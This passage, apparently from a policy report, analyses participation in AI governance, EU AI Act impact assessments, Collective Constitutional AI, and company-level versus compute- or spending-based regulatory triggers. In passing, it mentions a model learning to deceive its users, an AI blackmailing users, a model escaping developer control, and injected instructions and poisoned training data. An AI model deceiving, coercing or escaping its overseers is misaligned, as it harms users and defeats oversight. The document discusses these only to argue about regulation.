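| Partnership | A share in the decision under agreed rules | Disability groups and the office negotiate the conditions of use |
| Delegated power | Most of the votes, or a veto | A claimants' panel can block the purchase |
| Citizen control | Control of the whole programme | Claimants run the service |

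Arnstein did not count manipulation and therapy as participation at all. She called informing, consultation and placation tokenism, because officials still make the decision.

The most practical reason to involve affected communities is that they know things experts don't. Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, give the example of software that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients. Local patient groups know which dialects and idioms patients will use, and where a mistake would do the most damage. Test designers often miss this kind of harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 sets of safety tests and found that 170 looked only for familiar, predefined risks. Only five dealt with problems, including unequal harm to vulnerable groups, that other researchers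 had documented but safety testers had mostly ignored. Yu and colleagues recommend having outsiders help design the tests.

Legitimacy is another reason to give affected communities a say. Somebody has to decide how many wrongly delayed payments are acceptable in return for faster decisions, and an engineer has no special authority on that question. Fry (2025) argues in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that every risk-based law involves choosing whose interests matter most, and that this choice tends to leave out marginalised groups. Participation also makes an organisation more accountable, since people who heard its promises can complain when it breaks them.

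These reasons support different levels of participation. If officials only need local knowledge, a good survey may be enough, provided they act on the answers. Legitimacy requires more, because people who can only comment on a decision have not really shared in making it.

### An assessment, step by step

In December 2025 the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights published *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* for organisations that have to assess a system's effect on people's rights. The guide warns against treating the assessment as a checklist, and says it should help an organisation decide whether to use the system rather than justify a decision already made.

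Suppose a city's benefits office handles 40,000 disability claims a year and wants to use a general-purpose model to summarise the medical letters and flag claims that need a closer look.

The office first describes in detail which letters the model reads, what the caseworker sees, and what happens to a claimant's money after a flag. The last point can change the whole assessment. If payments stop during a review, the tool determines who goes without money for six weeks, even if the contract is for a summariser.

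Next, the office identifies the people affected, starting with claimants, whose circumstances differ. In this example, 10,000 of them have medical letters in a foreign language, and others have conditions that come and go. The office should also consider carers and the caseworkers who will have to defend the model's mistakes.

Then it consults them. The Danish Institute for Human Rights wants affected people or their representatives to take part at every stage of an assessment, and treats interviews with them as one of the main sources of evidence. In this case, a disability group might point out that people with fluctuating conditions look healthy in half their letters. A legal aid lawyer might add that many claimants are too frightened to open mail from the office, so they would not answer a letter asking for more evidence.

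With that information, the office can estimate the harm. Suppose a trial finds that the model wrongly flags 2% of claims with letters in the local language and 5% of claims with foreign-language letters. If there are 30,000 claims in the first group and 10,000 in the second, that makes 600 and 500 wrong flags. The overall error rate is only 2.75%, but claimants with foreign-language letters are a quarter of the total and receive 45% of the wrong flags. The office also has to judge how bad each mistake is, and claimants know more than the supplier about the effects of six weeks without payment.

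The office could now keep paying people during a review, send foreign-language letters straight to a caseworker, or drop the idea. It could also phone everyone the model flags. If there are 4,000 flags a year, including mistaken ones, and each call takes 20 minutes, the calls will take about 1,330 hours, or most of one employee's working year. The office should know this before it signs a contract that promises to save staff time.

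Finally, the office publishes the assessment and reviews it, perhaps after six months, against what happened. It is wise to decide in advance what result would make the office stop using the model, because everybody has a reason to continue once the old process is gone.

The office cannot do all of this alone, and neither could the developer:

| Only the office can answer | Only the developer can answer | They need each other to answer |
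|---|---|---|
| What happens to a claimant's payments after a flag? | What kinds of medical text, in which languages, did the model learn from? | Why does the model do worse on some claimants' letters? |
| How often do caseworkers overrule the model, and how long does an appeal take? | What failures has the developer seen in other long documents? | Would a different prompt or further training fix the problem? |
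| Could the office manage without the model? | Has the model changed since the trial, and will it change again? | After an update, which parts of the assessment are out of date? |

Critics of model-level rules emphasise the first column, and they are right that no frontier law requires anything in it. But a purely use-based rule would leave the second column blank unless it also entitled the office to answers from the developer.

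### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

Article 27 of the EU AI Act will soon require certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. These rights include privacy, non-discrimination and the right to challenge a decision in court.

The duty applies to public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, such as education, health care or housing. It also applies to companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. Systems for running critical infrastructure are exempt. The duty does not cover most private employers either, even though the Act treats software that screens job applicants as high-risk.

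A deployer has to describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, and the specific harms they may suffer. It must also explain how humans will oversee the system and what it will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, and updates the assessment when the facts change. In similar cases it may reuse an earlier assessment, including one by the system's provider. This saves work, but a provider's assessment would not contain the answers in the table's first column.

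Two of the steps in the benefits example are missing from this list. Article 27 does not require the deployer to consult anyone or publish the full assessment, although a separate part of the Act requires public authorities to enter a summary of the findings in an EU database. Consultation appears only in *Recital 96*, under which deployers "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate. A recital explains a law but creates no duty of its own. A public body that fully complies with Article 27 might not even reach the rung of Arnstein's ladder that involves informing the people concerned. It also has to notify the authority, but does not need anyone's permission.

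Human rights bodies have tried to fill the gap through guidance. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) asked the Commission to hold a public consultation on the questionnaire that deployers will fill in, and to require transparency and an effective remedy. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) argues that an assessment is meaningful only if affected groups take part in the discussion, and says deployers should record the discussion so that others can review it. *Proposing PaFRIA* offers deployers a participatory procedure built around the recital. A public register would also help. According to ECNL's *Fundamental rights impact assessments*, the Netherlands has a voluntary one for government algorithms, and the government intends to make it compulsory for algorithms with a significant impact.

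All of this was supposed to start on 2 August 2026 but will now start sixteen months later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* dates the regulation's entry into force to 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include benefits, hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. No deployer has yet had to do one of these assessments, so nobody knows whether they prevent harm.

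The amending law also lets a deployer copy relevant parts of its data protection assessment into the new one. This is sensible where the questions are the same, but many organisations already think about rights mainly in terms of data protection. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) studied AI in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits, including systems that help decide who gets a disability pension. It found that many of the people involved did not know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically. Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact* reports that the findings come from 38 interviews in five countries. That is thin evidence, but the result is what one would expect when a duty is new and few people have practised it.

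Riehle (2026), in *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems*, summarises the agency's other findings. Organisations often lacked a method for assessing any right beyond privacy and non-discrimination, and relied heavily on human oversight, which fails if staff trust the machine too much. The agency concluded that self-assessment is often insufficient, partly because organisations may do the minimum. It also worried that exemptions let some listed uses avoid being classed as high-risk, and so avoid the assessment. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, add that AI can affect more rights than the 23 the Act identifies.

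The benefits office may have a further problem if it adapts a general-purpose system itself. An organisation that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one legally becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The amended Act then requires the original provider to cooperate, for example by disclosing known limitations and failure modes and giving the new provider access for testing. This would give the office most of the answers in the table's second column. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer can therefore avoid having to help the office by adding one sentence to its terms of use. The office should then buy from another developer, though a small office with a tight budget may be tempted to go ahead anyway.

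### Asking the public about the model itself

Article 27 concerns one organisation's use of a system. There have also been attempts to give the public some influence over general-purpose models. The best documented took place in 2023, when Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the design in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

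Anthropic trained its models with a "constitution", a list of principles that the model uses to choose between answers. Its staff had written the existing list, partly from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In an experiment, 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and proposals they thought training could not deliver, which left 275 statements.

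The organisers did not simply take the most popular ones. Their software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted, and scored each statement by what they called group-aware consensus:

consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B, and that 95% of A and 50% of B agree with a statement. Four in five participants support it, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.50, or 0.475. It would fail, because the cut-off was 0.723, equivalent to about 85% agreement in both groups. This gives a dissenting group something close to a veto, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is a little unfair in calling the process a kind of majority rule. But the method protects only people who vote as a bloc. Deaf users, for instance, could be spread across both groups and lose every vote on a matter that concerned them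 most.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's put more weight on objectivity and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's had not specifically covered.

| Measure | Model with the public's constitution | Model with Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
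| General knowledge test, % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics test, % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Bias test, nine social categories | Less biased in all nine | More biased in all nine |
| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo points) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people (Elo points) | 0 | 22 |

The gaps are measured in Elo points, the scale used to rank chess players. The helpfulness gap could easily be chance. The harmlessness gap just reached statistical significance, and at that size raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53 times in 100. The models also answered some questions differently. For example, when asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's constitution explained why it was not, while the model with Anthropic's constitution declined to answer.

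So public input did not make the model worse, but it is less clear whether it gave the public control. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet checked this principle by principle. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Most people will agree that a chatbot should be both helpful and harmless, but that doesn't determine what it should do when it can't be both.

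Suresh and colleagues make a stronger criticism. The organisers kept the statements that nearly everyone liked and dropped contested ones, such as whether a model should put the individual or the common good first. Participants could not decide whether Anthropic should build the model, what data it should use or who could buy it. Suresh and colleagues therefore class the exercise as consultation in terms of what was at stake. An OpenAI project from August 2025 was also consultation in this sense. The company compared the views of more than 1,000 people in various countries with its written rules for model behaviour and changed some of the rules in response, but kept the final say.

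### The code of practice, and a reporting line in California

Drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was a larger exercise with more at stake, because developers can use the code to show they comply with the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office began the process in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere. Independent experts chaired four working groups and published three drafts for comment before the final text appeared in July 2025.

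By Arnstein's measure this was consultation, though some participants had a larger role. Because model developers would have to follow the code, they also had separate workshops with the chairs. In April 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that this gave developers privileged access, while civil society groups had to compete for attention in large online meetings. Reporters Without Borders had quit the process the month before, saying that industry had too much influence and that the draft neglected threats to reliable news.

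The dispute was also about which risks developers had to assess. Early drafts put large-scale discrimination on the list of systemic risks that every developer had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks for developers to consider. Rights groups, including the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, objected but did not get it back onto the main list. The workshops did not necessarily cause the change, since the chairs had their own reasons for concentrating on risks specific to the most capable models. But the nearly 1,000 participants had no vote on it, and the companies could have refused to sign.

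California's SB 53 gives the public a smaller role, and only after something has gone wrong. The state's Office of Emergency Services must give the public and developers a way to report critical safety incidents. From 2027 it must also send the governor and legislature an anonymized yearly report on these incidents. The reporting channel could be useful to an outside researcher who sees a model escape its developer's control, but not to a claimant whose payments stopped because of a model's bad summary. The statute defines critical safety incidents to include only events such as deaths or injuries from a catastrophic risk or from the theft of a model's weights.

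### Who the community is

The most serious practical objection to participation at the level of the model is that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list the people the model will affect, whereas a benefits office can list its claimants.

Suresh and colleagues argue that there is a limit to how much people can participate in shaping general-purpose models, partly because the companies have little reason to share control, and partly because useful participation depends on a particular setting. They imagine asking a high-school teacher whether it is more important for a model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions. The teacher could answer, but would have much more to offer on the risks of a specific tutoring program in their own classroom.

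Their solution is a layer between the model and its uses. They call it the subfloor, after the level surface that carpenters lay before the finished floor. It would hold shared data, tests and rules for a whole field, such as health care or journalism, and a union, charity or local government would own it. In their medical example, patient organisations pool recordings of different dialects and accents, use them to improve a shared transcription model, and set up regular checks for the errors they fear most. A clinic can then build on that work, and its patients and staff can still reject the software. In journalism, a union such as the NewsGuild might negotiate payment for everyone's work, since a freelance writer has no hope of bargaining alone with an AI company.

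This approach suits harms that are specific to a field. 500 clinics would not each have to repeat the same tests, just as testing by the developer saves downstream firms from repeating them. But the case studies are hypothetical, and somebody would have to pay for the new bodies. These bodies would also depend on the developer, which could make a year of checking out of date by changing the underlying model. Suresh and colleagues want developers to remain open to demands from the layers above, and a law could require developers to give notice of changes and answer questions.

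The proposal does little about a pandemic or a large cyberattack, because the affected community would be everyone, and the legislature is already supposed to represent everyone.

### Consultation as cover

The harshest criticism of participation has come from people who favour it. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation makes a decision look fair by appearing to involve people.

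Participatory design began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, where workers helped design the technology they would use in their jobs. Large American companies soon adopted the method for office equipment. According to *Power to the People?* (Birhane et al., 2022), these companies wanted better products at lower cost and sometimes got them, but participants were not required to benefit and were unlikely to gain any power.

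Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Participation as work includes everyone who labels images, corrects a chatbot or has their writing included in a training set, often without pay or even their knowledge. Participation as consultation means short projects in which designers ask for views and then leave. Sloane and colleagues report that when cities began to require public workshops before granting building permits, some workshops were held for show, and the experts ignored what they heard. Participation as justice means a long partnership that benefits both sides. They doubt that a company selling the same product everywhere can offer this.

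A law that requires only consultation could easily produce more of those workshops. The benefits office could hold two evening meetings, file the minutes and buy what it had already planned to buy. Claimants would have given up their evenings, and the office could tell a court or a newspaper that it had consulted them. That may be worse than no consultation, because it makes the decision harder to challenge.

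The risk is a reason to write the duty carefully rather than to drop it. The office can consult before it signs the contract, pay people for their time, and publish a reply to each main objection saying what it changed or why it refused, and an inspector can check that it did. People can also have actual power over a narrow question, such as a veto on stopping payments before a human has looked at the case. Sloane and colleagues accept consultation where nothing longer is feasible, but they want organisers to design it for the setting and keep a record. They also propose a public database of participation projects that failed.

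### Secret tests and rare disasters

Some information has to stay secret. If a developer published the questions that its model answered too well in a test on biological weapons, it would show people who want such weapons what the model could help them with. Public bodies have a milder version of the problem, since a benefits office that explains exactly what triggers a fraud check will help some people avoid one.

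Most of what affected people need to know is not dangerous to publish. A developer can disclose which risks it tested for, who did the testing, what level of risk it considered too high and what it did about the results, while only vetted experts see the test questions. California's SB 53 already works roughly like this. It lets companies redact published documents for reasons such as public safety or trade secrets, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why. Because companies choose what to redact, the public needs someone independent who can see the full version, as auditors in Illinois will.

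The public's lack of expertise is a harder objection to answer. A panel of randomly chosen citizens cannot estimate the chance that a model will help someone to make a virus more contagious, nor can most computer scientists. The constitution experiment, which surveyed people about how a chatbot should behave, gives this objection some support. Although that subject is far easier than virology, pilot runs produced poor data until the organisers screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends.

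Supporters reply that experts can estimate how likely a disaster seems and say how much they disagree. The panel can then say how much risk is tolerable for the sake of the benefits, and who should bear the burden of caution. Juries already decide difficult cases after hearing experts on both sides, and citizens' assemblies consider public policy in a similar way over several weekends. Companies now set the tolerable levels of risk themselves in their safety frameworks, and training in biology or engineering does not settle what those levels should be.

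The division is less clear when the estimates are poor. If one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in 100 and another at one in 100,000, choosing the right estimate matters far more than the panel's attitude to risk, and the panel has no good way to do so. Lay participation can therefore contribute much less on rare catastrophes than on everyday decisions about benefits, where harm is frequent and claimants have already experienced it.

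## Regulating the company, or combining several triggers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that regulation of the most advanced AI should start from the companies that build it, of which they counted between five and ten in the United States. They consider models and uses the wrong starting points, though lawmakers who debate the two mostly assume they must choose one or both.

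They expect training compute to become harder to count and a worse guide to danger. They also doubt that a better measure of a model would solve the problem, because some risks do not come from a single model. Use-based rules are poorly suited to a model that learns during training to deceive people, because its users will probably not notice and may be the ones it deceives. A law requiring users to manage the risk that their AI system will blackmail them makes little sense. Use-based rules can also apply very broadly. Under the first Texas bill, HB 1709, an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm helps decide who sees the advertisement.

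### A billion dollars a year

In Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute, a company takes on duties if it spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only work on broad, general-purpose models counts, so a bank could spend $2 billion on fraud detection software without being covered. The $1 billion figure is an illustration, and they would consider a different sum or a test based only on compute spending. They think legislators will find it easier to track a few companies' budgets than changes in how those companies train models.

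Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the duties should be. The lightest version would require disclosure, and the heaviest would resemble the constant inspection of nuclear power plants. In between, a company might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board.

Any such duties would apply to the company's conduct as a whole, which avoids the question of when a modified model becomes a new one. If a company adjusts its chatbot every week and the law requires a report on each new model, someone has to decide which of the year's 52 versions are new. A company-level rule could instead require a quarterly report on any major new ability or dangerous tendency the company has found in anything it is training, storing or running, plus an extra report when it makes a major decision between those reports.

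### Risks that no single model carries

Their examples are hypothetical, but most are easy to imagine. A company might guard its models well but be careless with an *algorithmic secret*, such as a much more efficient way to train. A foreign government that stole the secret could build powerful models of its own. A company might also fail to vet a new employee who then sabotages its internal safety systems. Or it might quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such failures.

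Other risks come from combining models. A developer can run hundreds of copies of a small model in parallel, each doing part of a larger job. If training that model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount counted toward a 10^26 threshold stays at 3 × 10^25 however many copies the developer runs. Or a company might have one model that is a very capable agent but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. Each could pass its own tests, and the danger would appear only when somebody connected them.

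Finally, a company might use a powerful model internally, for example to trade on financial markets. The risk would then depend partly on the company's trading strategy, its staff and the other systems connected to the model.

These examples support company-wide *duties* more strongly than a spending *trigger*. A law that covers a company because it trained one very large model can also regulate how that company vets its staff or protects its secrets. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this kind of hybrid as a sensible intermediate step. The choice of trigger matters mainly for a company whose models all fall below the compute threshold, perhaps because it gets good results from many small ones.

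People on several sides of the debate have accepted the argument for looking at the whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that outside auditors examine a developer's governance, computing hardware and internal use of AI as well as its models. Its many contributors include Ball and Ramakrishnan, but also Anderljung and Sastry, who made much of the case for compute thresholds, and O'Keefe. Contributors did not have to endorse every claim. There is little experience with such audits, however, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of the safety culture at any frontier company.

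### Banks and drugs

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare the regulation of medicines and banks. American law regulates medicines mainly product by product, which suits an industry where development takes years and the process barely changes. Once a drug has left the factory, its maker can seldom make it more dangerous. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. The Federal Reserve, for instance, gives closer scrutiny to American banks with at least $250 billion in assets.

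A company that runs a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people is more like a bank, in that it keeps changing its system while attackers look for new jailbreaks, plant instructions in web pages for AI agents to read, or slip malicious text into training data. The comparison works less well for open models, because published weights are more like a drug that has left the factory.

### California compares the triggers

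After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on frontier AI. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, was one of the group's three leaders. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) compares four kinds of trigger, each with a precedent in another field.

| Trigger | Possible test for AI | Precedent | Main difficulty |
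|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Firms with ten or fewer workers are partly exempt from keeping injury records | Misses small firms with influential models; catches big firms that are only trying out AI |
| Cost | Training compute, or its price | Some factories need a permit if they can emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year | Ignores how people get and use the model; needs frequent updating |
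| Model properties | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | Known only after training; experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| Downstream impact | Number of commercial users | EU rules for online platforms with 45 million monthly users | Known only after release; developers of open models may never know |

Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to start with the law's purpose. A law meant to spare start-ups could use headcount or revenue, one aimed at misuse could use test results, and one addressing large-scale disruption could use impact. They advise legislators to then consider timing, ease of measurement and outside verification, which are similar to the criteria SB 53 later set for its yearly review. An earlier AI rule in New York let companies decide whether it covered them, and a great many decided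 it did not.

Triggers based on impact have received less attention than compute, though the EU AI Act already gives them a limited role. When the Commission decides whether a model poses systemic risk, it may consider whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. User counts are a crude measure of impact, because ten million people might use one model to write birthday poems while a single agency uses another to decide who gets housing. Bommasani and colleagues therefore say that impact depends on the type of use as well as the amount.

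They conclude that generic developer-level thresholds seem "generally undesirable". The Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small organisation could build a hugely influential model, and even OpenAI and Anthropic were small by measures such as headcount. They also say legislators should not use training compute alone, and that it may work best as a cheap first filter.

This warning applies only partly to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea, which appeared three weeks later. It concerns customary measures of company size that take no account of the AI industry. Spending on AI research is specific to that industry, so a threshold based on it would not cover a supermarket chain that was merely trying out chatbots. The DeepSeek problem remains, because a company that builds a dangerous general-purpose model for much less than $1 billion a year would escape the rule. Arnold and Bernardo (2025),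 commenting on an earlier version in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, also preferred compute combined with other measures. They reasoned that the special problems of these models come from the models themselves, while the companies that make them vary a great deal.

### A start-up and a retailer

Suppose a start-up with 30 employees spends $8 million on a specialised model of virus genomes, trained with 10^23 FLOP. The model turns out to be very good at suggesting mutations that would help a virus evade vaccines. Meanwhile, a retailer with $60 billion in annual sales spends $1.2 billion in a year developing a general-purpose shopping assistant, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The assistant has 50 million users, and thorough tests find nothing dangerous.

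The $1 billion trigger covers the retailer but not the start-up. A compute threshold of 10^26, a revenue test or a count of users would do the same. Only a capability test would sort the two companies correctly, and there may be nobody with a reason to test the start-up's model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text would not cover the start-up even if it spent $2 billion, because its model is not general-purpose.

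Covering the retailer is a minor mistake if the duties are light. The retailer has the money and expertise to build something more capable next year, and a regulator might like to know in advance. Missing the start-up could be much worse. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier. If only a few firms were building them, a separate company-level rule might work. Otherwise they would invest heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would.

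If a law combines triggers by requiring a company to meet all of them, each added trigger can only shorten the list of companies covered. To add the start-up, the law has to cover companies that meet any one of the triggers. Brundage and colleagues suggest something like this, with one threshold for general capability and separate ones for particular risks, any of which would be enough. For the retailer, Arnold and Bernardo suggest an exemption process, which could release a model from some duties if it had been in use for months without materially adding to a particular risk.

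A spending trigger also gives companies a reason to split into subsidiaries. Three subsidiaries that each spent $400 million would all fall below a $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already disregard such divisions in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and that an attempt would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier. California's SB 53 addresses a similar tactic by including affiliates' revenue in a company's total.

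### What SB 53 and the federal blueprints combine

SB 53 already combines a compute threshold with a revenue test. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators added the revenue test to avoid overburdening small start-ups and first set it at $100 million. The committee's later analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the increase to $500 million among several changes made to satisfy opponents, so that figure was a political compromise rather than an estimate of which companies are dangerous.

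*More on SB 53*, a newsletter article critical of the bill, points out that the test counts all of a company's revenue, whether or not it comes from AI, and that about 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million. But the article accepts that most of them will license someone else's model, and the law does not regulate licensing. Its more serious complaint is that a model does not become safer because a small company trained it. The California Legislature conceded this in the law, which says that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

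Some of SB 53's duties apply to the company as a whole rather than to any one model. Large developers must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The law also protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a danger or a violation.

The federal proposals of 2026 combine compute and money in other ways. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Great American AI Act draft would exempt companies with revenue of $50 million or less from even the basic duties. Anthropic (2026), which would have to follow the rules itself, proposed a lower compute threshold alongside a choice of two financial tests. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Brad Carson's group, published its own plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*.

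| Law or proposal | Training compute | Company test |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025 | None | More than $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| California SB 53, 2025 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million in revenue, for the heavier duties |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | More than 10^26 | More than $50 million in revenue for any duties; further duties for large developers |
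| Anthropic, June 2026 | More than 10^25 | More than $500 million in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| ARI, August 2026 | At least 10^26 | At least $100 million a year on training |

Anthropic's plan would cover a company that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and earned $600 million from AI, but ARI's would not. None of the five would cover the start-up with the virus model.

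ARI's plan is the closest of these to bank supervision. Under SB 53 a company must follow its own safety framework, but ARI wants the federal government to set minimum standards for its contents. A standing team of examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would check whether the company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private auditors might eventually help check compliance, but the government would always judge the framework itself.

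Developers would also file a confidential report every quarter on how far they have automated their own AI research, including how much computing power goes to autonomous work and what share of the results a human checks. They would have four business days to report any major change. In an emergency, officials could halt the development or use of a model, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The whole system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. ARI wants the regulator to eventually replace the compute threshold with one based on capabilities.

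### How much of this answers the sociotechnical critics

Company-level regulation covers much of what critics such as Kroll and colleagues find missing from tests of models. An examiner could ask whether a deadline had cut a test short, or whether the company had listened to an engineer who objected to a release. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and largely agree with it. They write that safety is often best understood as a property of the systems and processes around a model.

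They add that the frontier companies will probably control the most widely used of those systems, at least for the foreseeable future. That is plausible for a chatbot, but not for a benefits office that buys access to a model and writes its own rules about what happens to people it flags. The office spends nothing on AI research, so no trigger in the table would apply to it.

A trigger based on the type of use, as Bommasani and colleagues suggest, comes closer. But if the resulting duties fall on the developer, they still do not require the office to phone a claimant before it stops a payment. That takes a rule about the office's own conduct. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some such rules may be justified but urge great caution in writing them. Banking law is divided in a similar way, with supervisors examining whether a bank is sound and consumer protection law governing how it treats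 borrowers.

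## Whether the AI safety field's technical background explains its proposals

Some critics blame the people who wrote the frontier proposals for gaps such as the omission of the benefits office. They argue that the computer scientists, mathematicians and philosophers who built the field of AI safety came to treat danger as a property of a machine and passed this view on to lawmakers. Wang, for instance, writes that the field's culture drives much of today's AI research and policymaking.

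The AI safety field's technical background explains its proposals only if the field is technical in a way that affects what its members notice, those members shaped the rules, and people with other training would have written different ones. The last condition is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe what other people would have written in 2023.

### A close-knit field

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues studied how the field sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They call the field an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They begin with an imagined computer science student whose path, they say, is much like those of real people in the field. The student joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language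 models, and spends the evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums.

The founding ideas they describe are mostly philosophical. They include effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. The word "technical" therefore describes the field only in part. Its philosophers and engineers share a concern with disasters that could strike everyone, which are not tied to a particular setting such as a hospital or benefits office.

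Members of this community now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, which Ahmed and colleagues say guarantees them a continuing voice in debates about AI. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds that researchers worried about extinction built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, and may have lost some of academia's strengths as a result. The community's influence is therefore plausible, but this evidence does not show that any statute would have been worded differently without it.

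### What conference papers reveal

Two studies have measured how AI safety differs from AI ethics, the field that studies bias, loss of privacy and other present harms. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the selected papers.

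About 83% of collaborations joined authors in the same category, a higher share than when the labels were shuffled at random. Only 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the safety and ethics camps. But 51% of the mapped authors had work that matched both the safety and the ethics keywords, so the camps are less separate than the 83% implies. People in any speciality also write mostly with close colleagues, so the 83% would be easier to interpret alongside the same figure for two other neighbouring fields, such as labour economics and the sociology of work.

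In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) mainly studied whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people, but their figures also bear on the field's technical character. They had a language model sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers, whose share stayed between 5% and 7%.

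The table gives the share of papers that used each method or kind of evidence. One paper can count in several rows.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers (2,182) | Ethics papers (4,226) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Model internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
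| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Only 11% of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. None of the safety papers mentions Black or African-diaspora communities, yet several ethics papers found that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, harm speakers of African American English.

The figures are strong evidence that published safety research is technical. They also show that ethics research draws on deployed systems less often than its reputation would suggest, since fewer than one ethics paper in 20 does so.

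Some of the contrast comes from the definitions. Silva and Oduro deliberately defined safety as narrowly as AI companies' frameworks do, and assigned most work on social bias in language models to ethics. They acknowledge that these choices guarantee part of their result on race, so they also checked measures that do not depend on how papers were sorted, such as the words an abstract uses for the harm. They were able to match some of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety to their own collection, and only 27% of those counted as safety under the narrower definition.

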